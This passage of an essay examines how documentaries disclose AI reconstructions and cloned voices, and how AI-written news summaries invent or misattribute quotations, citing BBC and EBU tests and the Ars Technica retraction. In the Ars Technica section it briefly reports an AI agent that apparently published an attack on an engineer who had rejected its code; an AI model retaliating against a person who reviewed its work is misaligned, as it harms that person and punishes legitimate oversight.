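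The Alliance's cue sheet has no place for this reasoning, and the sheet can stay in the production office. Under the Charter, by contrast, makers should share their documentation with users. Some archaeologists publish a second version of a model in false colors that show how strong the evidence is for each part. Documentary makers could likewise put their graded list on the film's website, though a small production could reasonably grade only the scenes that viewers might mistake for records.

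The Charter assumes that a person decided on each part of the model and can explain the decision. This assumption fits AI badly, because when a generator supplies a detail there may be no reasoning to record. The accurate entry is then that the software chose the detail and a named member of the team accepted it. This explains little, but it does require someone to look at the detail.

### Consent

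Even when every word in a scene is documented, the scene may use a person's face or voice against their wishes. The Alliance asks filmmakers to obtain consent, where appropriate, from the individuals or groups they simulate, and to consider cultural sensitivities. For example, some Aboriginal communities in Australia avoid pictures and recordings of people who have died, so a synthetic version of a dead person's voice could cause distress even if one relative had agreed.

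When the person is living, the details of their consent matter as much as the signature. In the documentary *On Top*, as Squire describes it, the software learned Jaime's earlier voice from old clips. Jaime then read the diary entries again, and the software carried the inflections of that reading into the earlier voice. Jaime therefore both approved the use of the lines and performed them. Someone who signs a general release for "voice and likeness" may never hear what the production makes them say. A useful consent record states the words, the purpose and whether the person has heard or seen the result.

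The dead can't be asked for permission, and those close to them may disagree. *Roadrunner* (2021) is a documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018. Its director, Morgan Neville, used an AI imitation of Bourdain's voice for a few lines that Bourdain had written but not recorded. Neville did not disclose this in the film, and viewers learned of it when he mentioned it to *The New Yorker*. He said he had checked with Bourdain's literary executor and with Ottavia Busia, Bourdain's estranged wife, but Busia publicly denied having approved it. *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022), by contrast, included a notice that it had recreated Warhol's voice with AI and with the Andy Warhol Foundation's permission.

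An estate's permission settles a legal question, but it is weak evidence of what the dead person would have wanted, especially if the heirs earn money from the film. Anything the person said on the subject while alive is better evidence. Often there is neither a statement nor a traceable heir, as must be true of many people in the photographs in *14th*. In those cases, the filmmaker can only be cautious about adding words or behavior.

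Journalists can't give powerful people a veto over films about them, but a living person who declines an interview has not agreed to an imitation of one.

### Alex Gibney's simulated interview with Elon Musk

Gibney's *Musk*, a highly critical documentary of nearly four hours, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on September 8, 2026. According to GDN Online's *Director Gibney says fear shadowed making of Musk documentary*, Gibney said at the festival that he had first approached Musk, who turned down an interview. Instead, a digital likeness of Musk, in a black leather jacket and a gaming chair, speaks to the camera throughout the film.

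The filmmakers took the simulated Musk's words from a database of everything Musk had said publicly, according to Eggert's review, *Musk* (2026). In the narration, Gibney says they decided to "edit together recordings of his actual words to create a simulated interview". The Canadian Press' *Why Alex Gibney used a digital version of Elon Musk* (2026), based on an interview with Gibney, reports that AI synced an image of Musk to his real voice and that the likeness delivers only lines he had said before. In *The AI in ‘Musk’ Is Cringe*, Gault (2026) traced several lines to sources including interviews with the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the comedian Bill Maher, and found that the quotations were genuine but that the filmmakers had lightly edited some of them.

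Gibney said he simulated Musk because Musk has often suggested that humanity lives in a computer simulation, which made the device "thematically appropriate and formally playful", and because he wanted audiences to question what was real. According to AP's *Ashley St. Clair and Alex Gibney on AI* (2026), he also meant it ironically, to convey the "reality of what he's done and unreality of his narrative". In Documentary magazine's interview *Embrace the Air of Unreality* (2026), Gibney discusses turning Musk's worldview inside out.

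The interview is well disclosed as a reconstruction. The opening voice-over explains that Musk refused to take part, as The Film Verdict's *Musk* notes, and the narration calls the interview simulated when his likeness appears. The likeness's oversized head and stiff movements also suggest that it is artificial. Gibney was more open here than with the actress in *Client 9*. However, the visual cues may become less noticeable. Minow (2026), in *Musk review*, observed that the artificial Musk "increasingly blends in" as the archive footage goes by.

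Viewers learn much less about how the filmmakers made it. The credits say only, "Certain visual images were created using AI," according to The Upcoming's *Musk* (2026), which doesn't identify the images. Strong (2026), in *Musk*, a review from Venice, found it unclear whether the likeness involved generative AI at all, and Screen Daily's *Gibney’s exhaustive documentary plays Venice ahead of berths in Toronto and London* (2026) described an animation with added AI tools. The Upcoming also seems to suggest that the likeness speaks tweets and other written statements as well as recorded ones. If so, the voice speaking the written statements can't be a recording. A cue sheet with a source for every line would settle this.

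The best argument for Gibney's interview is that the likeness of Musk speaks Musk's own words. As anlen and Cizek recount, Adam Bhala Lough, the director of *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025), also failed to get an interview with the head of a technology company, and had a chatbot built that composed its own replies. Gibney doesn't invent opinions for Musk. The likeness also looks openly satirical, and Gibney could hardly let Musk prevent the film by staying away.

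The main objection is that real footage of Musk saying these things already existed. Gault thought every quotation was more informative in its original setting, where viewers could see Musk's real face as he spoke to Peterson about his estranged daughter, and hear Peterson talking over him. Assessing each element of the reconstruction separately supports this. The words are documented and, according to Gibney, so is the voice, but the face, the grin, the room and the conversation are invented. Where video of a quotation existed, the likeness therefore added only invented details.

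It also combines remarks from a political conference and from Joe Rogan's podcast into a single interview. In ordinary footage, the picture jumps where an editor removes words, unless another shot covers the join. A generated face can move smoothly across the join, so viewers could miss edits like those Gault found. The film would be stronger if it showed the date and occasion of each remark on screen, which Gibney's team should be able to supply from its database.

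Gibney's lawyers approved the use of the likeness, but they were assessing legal risk, not whether Musk had agreed or whether the device was fair. Musk has called the film a "hit piece". NPR's *Elon Musk threatens to sue over Gibney documentary's "space lasers" claim* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Alex Spiro, threatened to sue for defamation before either of them had seen it. Spiro's letter focused on an exchange in which Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, discusses texts about having lasers in space that Musk sent her before the 2024 election. Spiro said this insinuated that Musk's satellites had tampered with votes, a claim that election officials had refuted. That exchange comes from a real interview, so labeling the simulated one would not affect it.

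## Wording and placing the disclosure in film, photographs and sound

A producer who has graded every detail of a reconstruction may have pages of notes, but the audience will read only a line or two, so someone has to decide which facts to include and where to put the disclosure. Many people come in late, look at their phones or see one scene on its own, though editors tend to picture a viewer who watches from beginning to end.

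### Ways to tell viewers

The Archival Producers Alliance strongly advises filmmakers to make clear to audiences what is synthetic. Its guidelines list several methods and leave the choice to the filmmaker, because the right method depends on the context and on what viewers already understand about the scene.

The most direct method is text on the picture, usually a *lower third*, a caption across the bottom of the frame. It tells viewers what they are watching while they watch it and has room for a full sentence. But it covers part of the image, and many directors dislike the interruption. Captions usually disappear after a few seconds, so anyone who looks up late misses them.

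A continuous mark, or *bug*, avoids that problem by staying in a corner of the screen, like a channel's logo, for as long as the synthetic material lasts. But it has room for only a word or two, it is tiny on a phone, and viewers have learned to ignore the corners where channels put their logos.

The Alliance also suggests a visual code, such as a special border, a change in the picture's proportions or a color treatment. A code doesn't interrupt the film, and it shows viewers who know it exactly where each sequence starts and ends. But teaching viewers the code is difficult. The sprocket holes in *Mighty Times* meant "staged" only to people who had read the disclaimer. Color and proportions are also awkward choices, because the Alliance wants filmmakers to keep old photographs in their original form. If a director tints both the AI scenes and genuine photographs, viewers can't use the tint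 to tell them apart.

A narrator or a person in the film can acknowledge the AI aloud, as Alex Gibney does in *Musk*. One spoken sentence can include the reason for using it, which a caption rarely has room for. It also reaches blind viewers and people who aren't looking at the screen. In a film without a narrator, somebody on camera needs a natural reason to mention the AI. A spoken disclosure is as brief as a caption, and people watching with the sound off will miss it unless the film has subtitles.

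An opening card leaves every scene untouched and can hold the fullest explanation, including the sources. The Alliance advises against relying on cards alone, warning that teachers and advertisers often take excerpts from films and that viewers may miss the beginning or the end. Even a viewer who reads the card has to work out later which scenes it referred to.

A disclosure at the end of a programme comes after viewers have already formed their beliefs. In October 2025 *Dispatches*, a current affairs series on Britain's Channel 4, ended an episode about AI in the workplace by revealing that its presenter was AI-generated, according to Advanced Television's *Channel 4’s Dispatches deploys AI presenter* (2025). The presenter had appeared throughout, apparently reporting from different locations. The producers delayed the disclosure to show how convincing the technology had become, and it worked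 as a stunt. But anyone who switched off early was left believing that a real reporter had visited those places.

For the end credits, the Alliance recommends naming the AI tools and their versions, the companies involved, and the artist or writer of the prompts. These credits are fair to the people who did the work and useful to other filmmakers, but few viewers will read them, since streaming services often shrink the credits to advertise the next program. In its advice on AI transparency, updated in May 2026, the BBC classes credits as *indirect* disclosure and requires *direct* disclosure, at the point where people see or hear the material, whenever AI risks materially misleading them.

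The Alliance also wants filmmakers to acknowledge AI in trailers and press releases. Trailers tend to use the most dramatic shots, which may well be the generated ones if little footage survives. Adding a line of text is easy, but the marketing team that cuts the trailer often works from files without captions. According to PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the Alliance hoped that broadcasters would build its principles into their delivery requirements. Those requirements would be a good place to insist on captioned versions of every AI shot.

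### The EU Code's rules for labels

Filmmakers whose work reaches viewers in the European Union have more detailed instructions. Article 50 of the AI Act requires clear disclosure of a deepfake no later than a person's first exposure to it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, explains how to do that. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, but anyone who doesn't sign has to prove that their own measures are adequate.

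The label's main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", or the equivalent in the national language where the law requires that. The Commission provides free icons, one with the word "generated", one with "modified" and a plain one that users can add their own text to. When it tested designs in several member states, people noticed all of them, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The Code also encourages signatories to say what the AI changed, such as a face, but doesn't require it.

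Viewers must be able to recognize the label at once, without clicking on anything, and it must stay up long enough for them to notice it. Signatories of the Code have to show it at the beginning of a video, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as commercials. The Code encourages but does not require them to keep it up throughout a deepfake sequence. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act add that a notice only at the start is not enough if viewers can be expected to join later. A notice that people can easily miss, for instance in the terms of use or under layers of menus, doesn't count.

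The Code's lighter rules for "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works differ mostly in where the label goes. In a streaming app it can sit beside the picture. For a cinema or an exhibition it can appear on the ticket, in a leaflet or on the packaging. People must still see it by the time of their first exposure to the deepfake, yet the Code mentions end credits as one possible place. That is hard to reconcile with the deadline, since the credits come after every deepfake in the film. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there is no detailed guidance on how this flexible regime should work. Until there is, a cautious filmmaker would use end credits only to supplement an earlier notice.

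Documentary makers probably can't rely on the lighter rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a documentary with deepfakes may sometimes be evidently creative, but when a deepfake is both informative and creative, the informative character "should always prevail" and the standard rules apply. Courts may read the Act differently, but for now the makers of a film like *14th* would take a risk by showing it in the EU with only a discreet notice.

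### What different wordings leave open

The European Commission's Code states that its labels are meant to inform people of content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. A filmmaker who only follows the Code has therefore supplied only a process label. The wordings below go progressively further. Ruth Kerr is an invented witness.

| Wording | What viewers learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
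| "AI-generated" | Software made the picture or sound | Whether the event happened, and whether there is any evidence for the scene |
| "Digitally altered" | Something differs from the original | What changed, how much, and whether AI changed it |
| "Reconstruction" | This is not footage of the event | The method and the evidence |
| "Reconstruction made with AI, based on court transcripts" | This is not footage, software made it, and there are documents behind it | Whose testimony the scene follows, and which details the transcripts don't mention |
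| "AI reconstruction of Ruth Kerr's testimony. Faces are imagined." | Whose account this is, and what the makers invented | Whether Kerr was right |

The notice "Based on court transcripts" may mislead viewers, because a transcript records what people said in court, not what happened. Witnesses contradict one another, and some lie. Viewers may assume that the judge or jury accepted the story shown, even if it comes from one witness. Naming the witness prevents this, just as Errol Morris made it clear whose version of the Dallas shooting each of his scenes followed. The notice that names the witness is nine words long and the one about transcripts is eight, so either takes about three seconds to read at the 160 to 180 words a minute usual for subtitles.

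"Reconstruction" also implies that the makers had evidence to work from. If they know little beyond the fact that a meeting took place, "imagined scene" is more honest.

The BBC's advice allows a single notice when producers use AI to help make a reconstruction, so the word "reconstruction" may be enough. Producers have to mention AI only if its use might materially add to the risk of misleading people. This is reasonable for a generated street or ship, because the most important fact is that nobody filmed the event. The method matters more when the scene shows a real person, because viewers who read "reconstruction" usually expect actors, but a generated likeness may look exactly like the person. Adding "AI" to the label is easy, and a label under the EU's Code must include those letters.

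Vague technical terms can also confuse viewers. In Netflix's documentary about Lucy Letby, a British nurse convicted of murdering babies in her care, two contributors appeared behind AI-altered faces. A notice described one of them as "digitally anonymised". TV Guide's *Lucy Letby Netflix documentary slammed for ‘AI’ interview with victim’s mum* reported that it was unclear whether the filmmakers had altered only the contributors' faces and voices or had animated them entirely. The credits did not mention AI, and Netflix confirmed its use afterward. Many viewers reacted badly. A better notice might have said, "She is speaking in her own words. AI has replaced her face and voice to protect her identity." Viewers needed to know whether the words were hers, and this notice would be accurate only if they were.

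When the BBC (2025) studied how to label its own use of AI, audiences said they wanted to know how and why it had used AI, not just that it had. They preferred to see the label before the content, so they didn't feel duped. They also said labels would become meaningless if they marked every small use, such as grammar checks. The BBC rejected the "sparkle" icon common in the technology industry because some companies use it to mark any new feature. It chose a hexagon and the heading "How we used AI", with further details in a drop-down menu, and began a trial on its live sports pages.

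That design suits a web page better than a film, since a television viewer can't open a menu mid-scene. It also focuses on reassuring audiences that staff were in control and that AI brought them some benefit. The audiences wanted that reassurance and the BBC has an interest in providing it, but an editor may have supervised every frame of a scene that is mostly guesswork. A notice on a reconstruction should tell viewers how much of the scene is guesswork before it describes how the broadcaster used AI.

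### A 52-minute film and three viewers

This example uses an invented film about a robbery trial in 1962. It contains six AI sequences, each following one witness's testimony. They begin at 2:10, 9:30, 17:00, 24:20, 36:00 and 47:15, and each lasts between 40 and 80 seconds. They total 5 minutes and 40 seconds, or about 11% of the film. Commercial breaks come after 13, 27 and 40 minutes of the film.

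One viewer watches from the start. Another joins at minute 20 and sees only the last three sequences. A third sees a 30-second clip from the middle of the 80-second fourth sequence.

| Plan | From the start | Joins at minute 20 | Sees only the clip | Text over the scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening card and end credits | One notice, 47 minutes before the last sequence | Three unmarked sequences, then the credits | No notice | None |
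| Notice at the start and after each break | Four notices, none during a sequence | Sees the fourth sequence before any notice | No notice | None |
| Caption for the first 5 seconds of each sequence | Notice on all six | Notice on all three | No notice | 30 seconds |
| 5-second caption every 20 seconds of each sequence | Notice on all six | Notice on all three | At least one full caption | 95 seconds |
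| Caption throughout each sequence | Notice on all six | Notice on all three | Notice throughout | 340 seconds |

The second plan meets the minimum that the EU's Code sets for broadcasters who can't repeat the disclosure at regular intervals. The latecomer still watches the fourth sequence, at 24:20, with no warning until the break at minute 27. The Code also suggests keeping the label on screen during the deepfake, which would help this viewer more than the reminders it requires after commercials.

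A caption at the start of each sequence works for both people who watch the broadcast, but a clip will usually leave it out. A 30-second clip taken from within the fourth sequence can begin at any point in that sequence's first 50 seconds, and it includes part of the caption only if it begins in the first five. If every starting point is equally likely, nine out of ten clips contain no notice.

Repeating the caption fixes most of this. If a 5-second caption begins every 20 seconds, any clip of at least 25 seconds from inside a sequence contains one complete caption. A 10-second clip can still have no caption, as can a longer one that includes only the last 15 seconds of the first sequence. A caption that stays up throughout avoids both problems, though someone who reposts the clip could still crop it out.

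The best combination for this film is a short caption, "AI reconstruction", that stays on screen throughout all six sequences, with the witness's name added for the first few seconds of each. An opening card can explain what the caption means and that the faces are imagined. A director who finds 340 seconds of text unbearable could use the repeated caption instead. The opening card alone puts much less text on screen, but it helps only viewers who see the start of the film, and they need the least help.

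### Photographs and voices

A photograph that a filmmaker has animated or colorized is still partly a record. Labeling it "AI-generated" hides this, but without a notice viewers may assume all of it is authentic. A caption such as "Photograph, 1868. Movement added with AI" distinguishes the original from the addition. In print or online, the same caption can go directly under the picture, with the EU's "modified" icon on the image.

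Showing the original is better than any wording, because people can see for themselves what the software added. In July 2025 Google presented *Moving Archives*, a project with the Harley-Davidson Museum that used AI to animate pictures from the museum's collection. Token Runner quotes Google's description, which says that visitors "can switch easily" between the original image and the AI video. Visitors who don't use the switch will see only whichever version comes up first, so it is safer to open with the original.

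Television viewers can't switch between the original photograph and the animated version, but an editor can hold the original on screen for two or three seconds before it starts to move. Viewers then see the record become a reconstruction, and the effect may be stronger because they know the photograph was still. In *IWC creative director Mark Downie on using AI*, Downie advises producers new to the technology that a photo or painting can still have more impact than an AI clip.

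Sound is harder to label because a recording has no corner or border for a mark. For audio deepfakes, the European Commission's Code requires a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, with reminders at intervals where appropriate and at least after interruptions. If there is a screen, as on a phone or in a car, a visual label must appear there too. Signatories may use an *earcon*, a short sound that stands for a message as an icon does, but only if they also teach the public what it means. The Code allows the disclaimer to be in the language of the recording or in English. English would be a poor choice for, say, a Portuguese podcast with elderly listeners, since the Commission's guidelines require notices that the audience can easily understand.

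In a documentary, a cloned voice usually plays over pictures, so a caption can appear while it is speaking. *Roadrunner*, the documentary about Anthony Bourdain, had no such caption. Its director, Morgan Neville, told *The New Yorker* that, apart from one line the interviewer had identified, viewers probably couldn't tell which words came from the software. The film also used genuine recordings of Bourdain, and viewers who learn that some of his speech is synthetic, but not which parts, have grounds to doubt all of it. The caption "Anthony Bourdain's words, read by an AI voice" on the synthetic lines would have been enough to prevent that doubt.

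The notice in *The Andy Warhol Diaries* mentioned the AI and the foundation's permission but included nothing about the words. Warhol dictated the diaries by telephone to his assistant Pat Hackett, who wrote them up. The synthetic voice therefore reads Hackett's text of what Warhol said, with a delivery that nobody recorded. A fuller notice would identify the diary as the source of the words and the delivery as imagined. In a series, the notice should appear in every episode, because viewers can start with any of them.

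### Whether a distinctive style is enough

The British network ITV used visual style to set AI reconstructions apart from archive footage in *Terror in the Skies: Stopping the Liquid Bomb Plot*, a documentary about a 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. It was broadcast on July 26, 2026. Creamer (2026), in *ITV Exposure doc to use AI for drama recon*, reported that the producers used AI to recreate the people involved, key events, and places too dangerous or remote to film, such as the area of Pakistan where Al Qaeda ran training camps. They recruited performers through Twinnin, a company that licenses people's likenesses for AI use, and an editor used prompts to change the performers' faces and bodies into "stylised characters". The senior producer, Tim Maynard, said that AI gave the scenes an "impressionistic" look that was distinct from both archive footage and conventional drama.

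What ITV told viewers on screen about these scenes is unconfirmed. Creamer's article and TVBEurope's *ITV News debuts first use of AI in current affairs*, both previews of the film, mention only a credit for the performers in the end titles. The catalogue entry, STV Player's *Terror in the Skies*, describes the plot in one line and does not mention AI. A publicity still in Creamer's article carries the credit "AI generated image". Natalie Hill, the executive producer, called transparency essential, and the team wrote its own guidelines, so there may well have been a caption. The performers' credit could not have told viewers that AI was used, because it only acknowledges the people whose bodies the software worked from, and viewers could easily take it for an ordinary cast list.

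Token Runner describes a clearer case from the BBC World Service, which in March 2026 released five AI-animated adaptations of *Witness History*, a program in which people recall events they lived through. The BBC described them as "created using generative AI technology". This wording covers the method but doesn't distinguish the animation from the testimony, the distinction that matters most in a program built on eyewitnesses. If the adaptations use the original interviews, "Original interview, AI animation" would be shorter and more informative. Token Runner doesn't specify whether the BBC's wording appears in the videos or only beside them.

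There is a good argument that films whose style makes the reconstruction obvious need little more disclosure. A caption on a scene that looks like a watercolor would tell most people something they could already see, and Morris needed no captions in *The Thin Blue Line*. EU guidance partly supports this. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI-generated cartoon of an existing historical image is not a deepfake, so the EU's deepfake rule does not require a label. The guidelines also ask deployers to consider the context and what the audience expects.

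The argument weakens as the pictures become more realistic. Banijay's IWC Media made a documentary for the British channel 5 about the eight attempts on Queen Victoria's life, scheduled for January 31, 2026. The producers used AI to depict the attacks because they could not afford actors. The AI material had less detail and color information than filmed drama, and the team used this to create a "softer, film-like look". Donna Mulvey-Jones, Banijay's director of post-production, said that this helped the sequences fit in with archive and filmed material. The style that distinguished them from modern footage therefore also made them blend in with old footage. Downie reported that the sequences were so convincing that the producers had to flag that they were not drama, in line with the channel's guidance.

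No one could have mistaken those scenes for a record, since the attacks on Queen Victoria took place between 1840 and 1882, before film cameras were in use. The danger was that people would think they were watching actors. For an event in 2006, when many people carried cameras and surveillance footage was common, a soft or grainy picture could pass for genuine footage. A look that adequately signals reconstruction in a film about Queen Victoria may therefore not be enough in a film about a terrorist plot.

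Producers also can't easily judge whether a scene's style will show viewers that it is a reconstruction. Maynard knew how the ITV scenes differed from archive footage because his team had made them. A viewer who has just tuned in has nothing to compare them with, and may never have seen the plotters' real faces. In its guidelines, the Commission tells deployers to consider everyone they can expect in the audience, including children, the elderly and people who know little about AI. If the material would look authentic to these groups, it may be a deepfake even if most people would recognize it as artificial.

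A signal that depends on the software's shortcomings won't last either. Early results for the Queen Victoria film included television aerials on the roofs of Victorian London and horses with three legs. Between December and January, the longest clip the software could make doubled from five seconds to ten. Viewers who have learned to spot AI by its mistakes will be fooled when the mistakes disappear. A style the director chose because it looks unreal, such as line drawing, will still look unreal as the software improves.

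An unmistakably drawn style shows viewers only that a scene is not footage. An animated interrogation looks the same whether it follows a court transcript word for word or the writer made it up. A filmmaker using a drawn style can therefore leave out the warning that the scene is not footage, but should still tell viewers where it came from, with a line such as "Dialogue from the police transcript". Photorealistic scenes need both statements in words. So do cloned voices, because filmmakers use them to sound like the real speaker.

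## Marking reconstruction in AI-written summaries and quotations

An invented sentence looks exactly like a genuine one on the page, so readers of AI-written text depend on how carefully the publisher has handled quotation marks, attribution and links. Writers have no equivalent of the drawings a filmmaker can use to keep a reconstruction from being mistaken for footage.

### How a model writes a summary

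Software can shorten a document in two ways. *Extractive* programs copy sentences from it unchanged, although a copied sentence can mislead out of context. *Abstractive* programs, including the language models behind AI assistants, write new sentences. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the document and the text so far, and the software picks one of the more probable ones.

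The document strongly affects the probability of each token the model generates, so the model often reproduces a passage exactly, but nothing in the process guarantees it. An opening quotation mark is one more token, and the model usually follows it with something the speaker might plausibly say. If the output drifts into paraphrase partway through the quotation, the closing quotation mark still appears.

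Assistants that answer questions about the news usually run a web search and pass extracts from several pages to the model together. An extract may have lost its date or the speaker's name, which makes it easier for the model to produce a composite.

### The BBC's test of four assistants

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It normally blocks these assistants from its website, but it lifted the blocks for the test and asked each assistant to use BBC News sources where possible. Forty-five BBC journalists, who knew the subjects but not which assistant had produced which answer, reviewed 362 answers. The BBC reported in February 2025 that 51% of the answers had "significant issues". Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors.

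The report's 13% figure probably overstates the share of faulty quotations. The foreword presents it as the share of quotes from BBC articles that the assistants had altered or that did not appear in the cited article. The researchers found eight such quotes and divided by 62, the number of answers containing BBC quotes. Some of those answers probably contained more than one quote, which would make the total number of quotes higher than 62. Eight cases are also too few to rank the assistants, though none came from ChatGPT.

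After the singer Liam Payne died, his family said they would remember his "kind, funny and brave soul". Perplexity quoted this as "kind, loving, and brave soul". A grieving family might well have said that, which is probably why the model produced it, and readers would have had no reason to check. In another answer, Perplexity quoted the Covid-19 inquiry's report as calling the early response to the pandemic in Wales "passive, slow and disjointed". Those were the words of a lawyer for bereaved families. The wording was right, but the misattribution presented one side's allegation as an official finding.

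The BBC had an interest in the result, since it wants control over how AI companies use its journalism. Many reviewers judged answers drawn from their own articles, and a small check found only moderate agreement between reviewers. These are reasons to treat the 51% as approximate. These problems matter less for the quotations, which anyone can compare with the article.

### The larger study and a newer measurement

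The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a much larger test, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of the same assistants, in 14 languages, and collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45%. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers.

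Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotes. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. The quotations in the examples were false in several different ways.

| What the assistant produced | What the evaluators found | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán described as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" (Gemini) | The phrase is not in the cited source | Apparently invented |
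| EU membership criteria "remain unmet" (Perplexity, on Türkiye) | The European Parliament's words were that the criteria "are not up for negotiation" | Altered, with a different meaning |
| Justin Trudeau called US tariffs a "stupid trade war" (ChatGPT) | Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do" | Probably a news paraphrase turned into a quotation |
| Volodymyr Zelensky called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" (ChatGPT) | The minister Yulia Svyrydenko had said it | Right words, wrong speaker |

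The assistants had improved. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The comparison is rough because the second round covered 237 answers and used free versions of the assistants, while the first mostly used paid ones.

The EBU does not seem to have repeated the test in 2026. When the EBU called for stronger AI rules that July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. The 45% is therefore the latest result, but the assistants have changed a great deal since then.

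In a newer study of a simpler task, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet. In February and March 2026 they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare each sentence with the article, and its verdicts matched those of human checkers 94% of the time on a sample of 880 sentences.

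In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% could not be confirmed from the article. The share of supported sentences was highest in Edge, at 88.3%, and lowest in Chrome, at 76.6%. Only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's had every sentence supported. A reader is therefore likely to meet at least one unsupported sentence in a summary, though often a minor one.

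The researchers also read the faulty sentences in their sample to see what had gone wrong. Outright invention was rare, at nine of 880 sentences, but those nine were spread across nine of the 90 summaries. Misattribution was the most common error. Typically, two people had said different things and the summary attributed both statements to both people, which a careful editor outside AI would call a composite.

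These results are better than the EBU's, partly because the task is easier. A browser summarizes a single article that is already open, while an assistant answering a question has to find its sources and combine them. A publisher can therefore expect more problems in a summary of ten reports than in a summary of one.

### Apple's news notifications

In December 2024, Apple introduced its AI features to British iPhones, including one that condensed several notifications from the same app into a line or two on the lock screen. Within days, users saw a summary of BBC News alerts that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The summary condensed two other BBC headlines correctly, which made the false claim more believable.

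The BBC complained, and other cases came to light. In November, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. In January 2025, a summary of BBC Sport alerts reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship hours before the final, which he did win that evening. Another summary turned a story about the Brazilian tennis player João Lucas Reis da Silva into a claim that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

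Apple marked these summaries with a small symbol that meant nothing to users who had not learned it. The BBC's name and logo were far more prominent, so readers could reasonably think the BBC had written the words. On January 6 Apple promised an update that would make it clearer which lines were AI summaries. Ten days later, in test software, it switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. It restored news summaries as an option in iOS 26, released in September 2025, with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

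Apple first proposed a clearer process label, which would have shown who wrote the line but left the error in place. The BBC could not correct the line either, because it had not published it. Publishers have reason to worry about such errors. In a BBC survey that the EBU and BBC published with their study, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

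### Invented quotations at *Ars Technica*

On February 13, 2026, the technology site *Ars Technica* published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code submitted by an AI agent, which had then apparently published an attack on him. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog post on the affair, but he had never written them. Techdirt reprinted his objection that they "were not written by me, never existed".

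The site retracted the article two days later. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) attributed the retraction to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called them a serious failure of the site's standards. It added that its written policy already reflected the risks of relying on such tools. Later that month, Futurism confirmed that the site had dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards, who covered AI.

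Edwards explained on Bluesky that he had been working with a fever and had tried an AI tool to extract exact quotations from the post. When the tool refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and got paraphrases that he took for Shambaugh's words. If that is right, he was trying to follow the verbatim rule and broke it because he trusted the software to copy the text exactly. Searching the blog post for each quotation would have exposed the error in a minute or two.

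No label could have made the article honest. Quotation marks mean that someone said the words inside them, so a newspaper that prints a made-up quotation with a note that AI wrote it is contradicting itself.

### A procedure for summaries

Every quotation in an AI-written summary should be checked against the source. A program can do this by searching the source for the exact words, ignoring differences in spacing. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes such a check on software that extracts parents' concerns from interview transcripts, with a supporting quote for each. Exact matches made up 95% of quotes from DeepSeek-V3.2, 46.9% from GPT-5.4 and 40.6% from Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. Ignoring punctuation raised the last two to 59.4% each. These are not general error rates, because the test covered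 only ten interviews and the instructions called for concerns in the parents' own words without requiring exact quotation. They do show how much the result depends on the model when nobody checks the quotes.

If a quotation doesn't match its source, the editor should restore the original words or remove the quotation marks. Even if it matches, someone still has to confirm who was speaking and read the surrounding sentences. When the source is a recording, the editor should check the quotation against the audio, since an AI transcript is itself a reconstruction.

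**AI summaries should attribute each claim to the person who made it.** In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the proposed American ban on TikTok and asked them questions a reporter might ask. They found unsupported content in 12 of 40 answers. Often the tools had turned a senator's opinion or a quoted source's worry into a statement of fact. NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources, had errors in 13% of its answers, compared with 40% for ChatGPT and for Gemini. The sample is small and one researcher judged all the answers, but the recommendation that every claim carry a marker pointing to the passage behind it is sensible. If two people said different things, each needs a separate sentence.

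AI-written summaries should separate what the sources state from what the writer infers. The BBC's reviewers noticed that assistants often ended with a conclusion that had no source. Copilot, for example, closed an answer about the Labour Party's promises by calling them "a comprehensive plan". Editors should cut such a conclusion or rewrite it as an inference in its own sentence, giving the reasons for it and beginning with words such as "This suggests".

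**A summary should indicate when it combines sources.** A line such as "Summary of three reports, March to September" shows readers that the statements come from different occasions. Dates within the text are more useful because they also show which statement came first.

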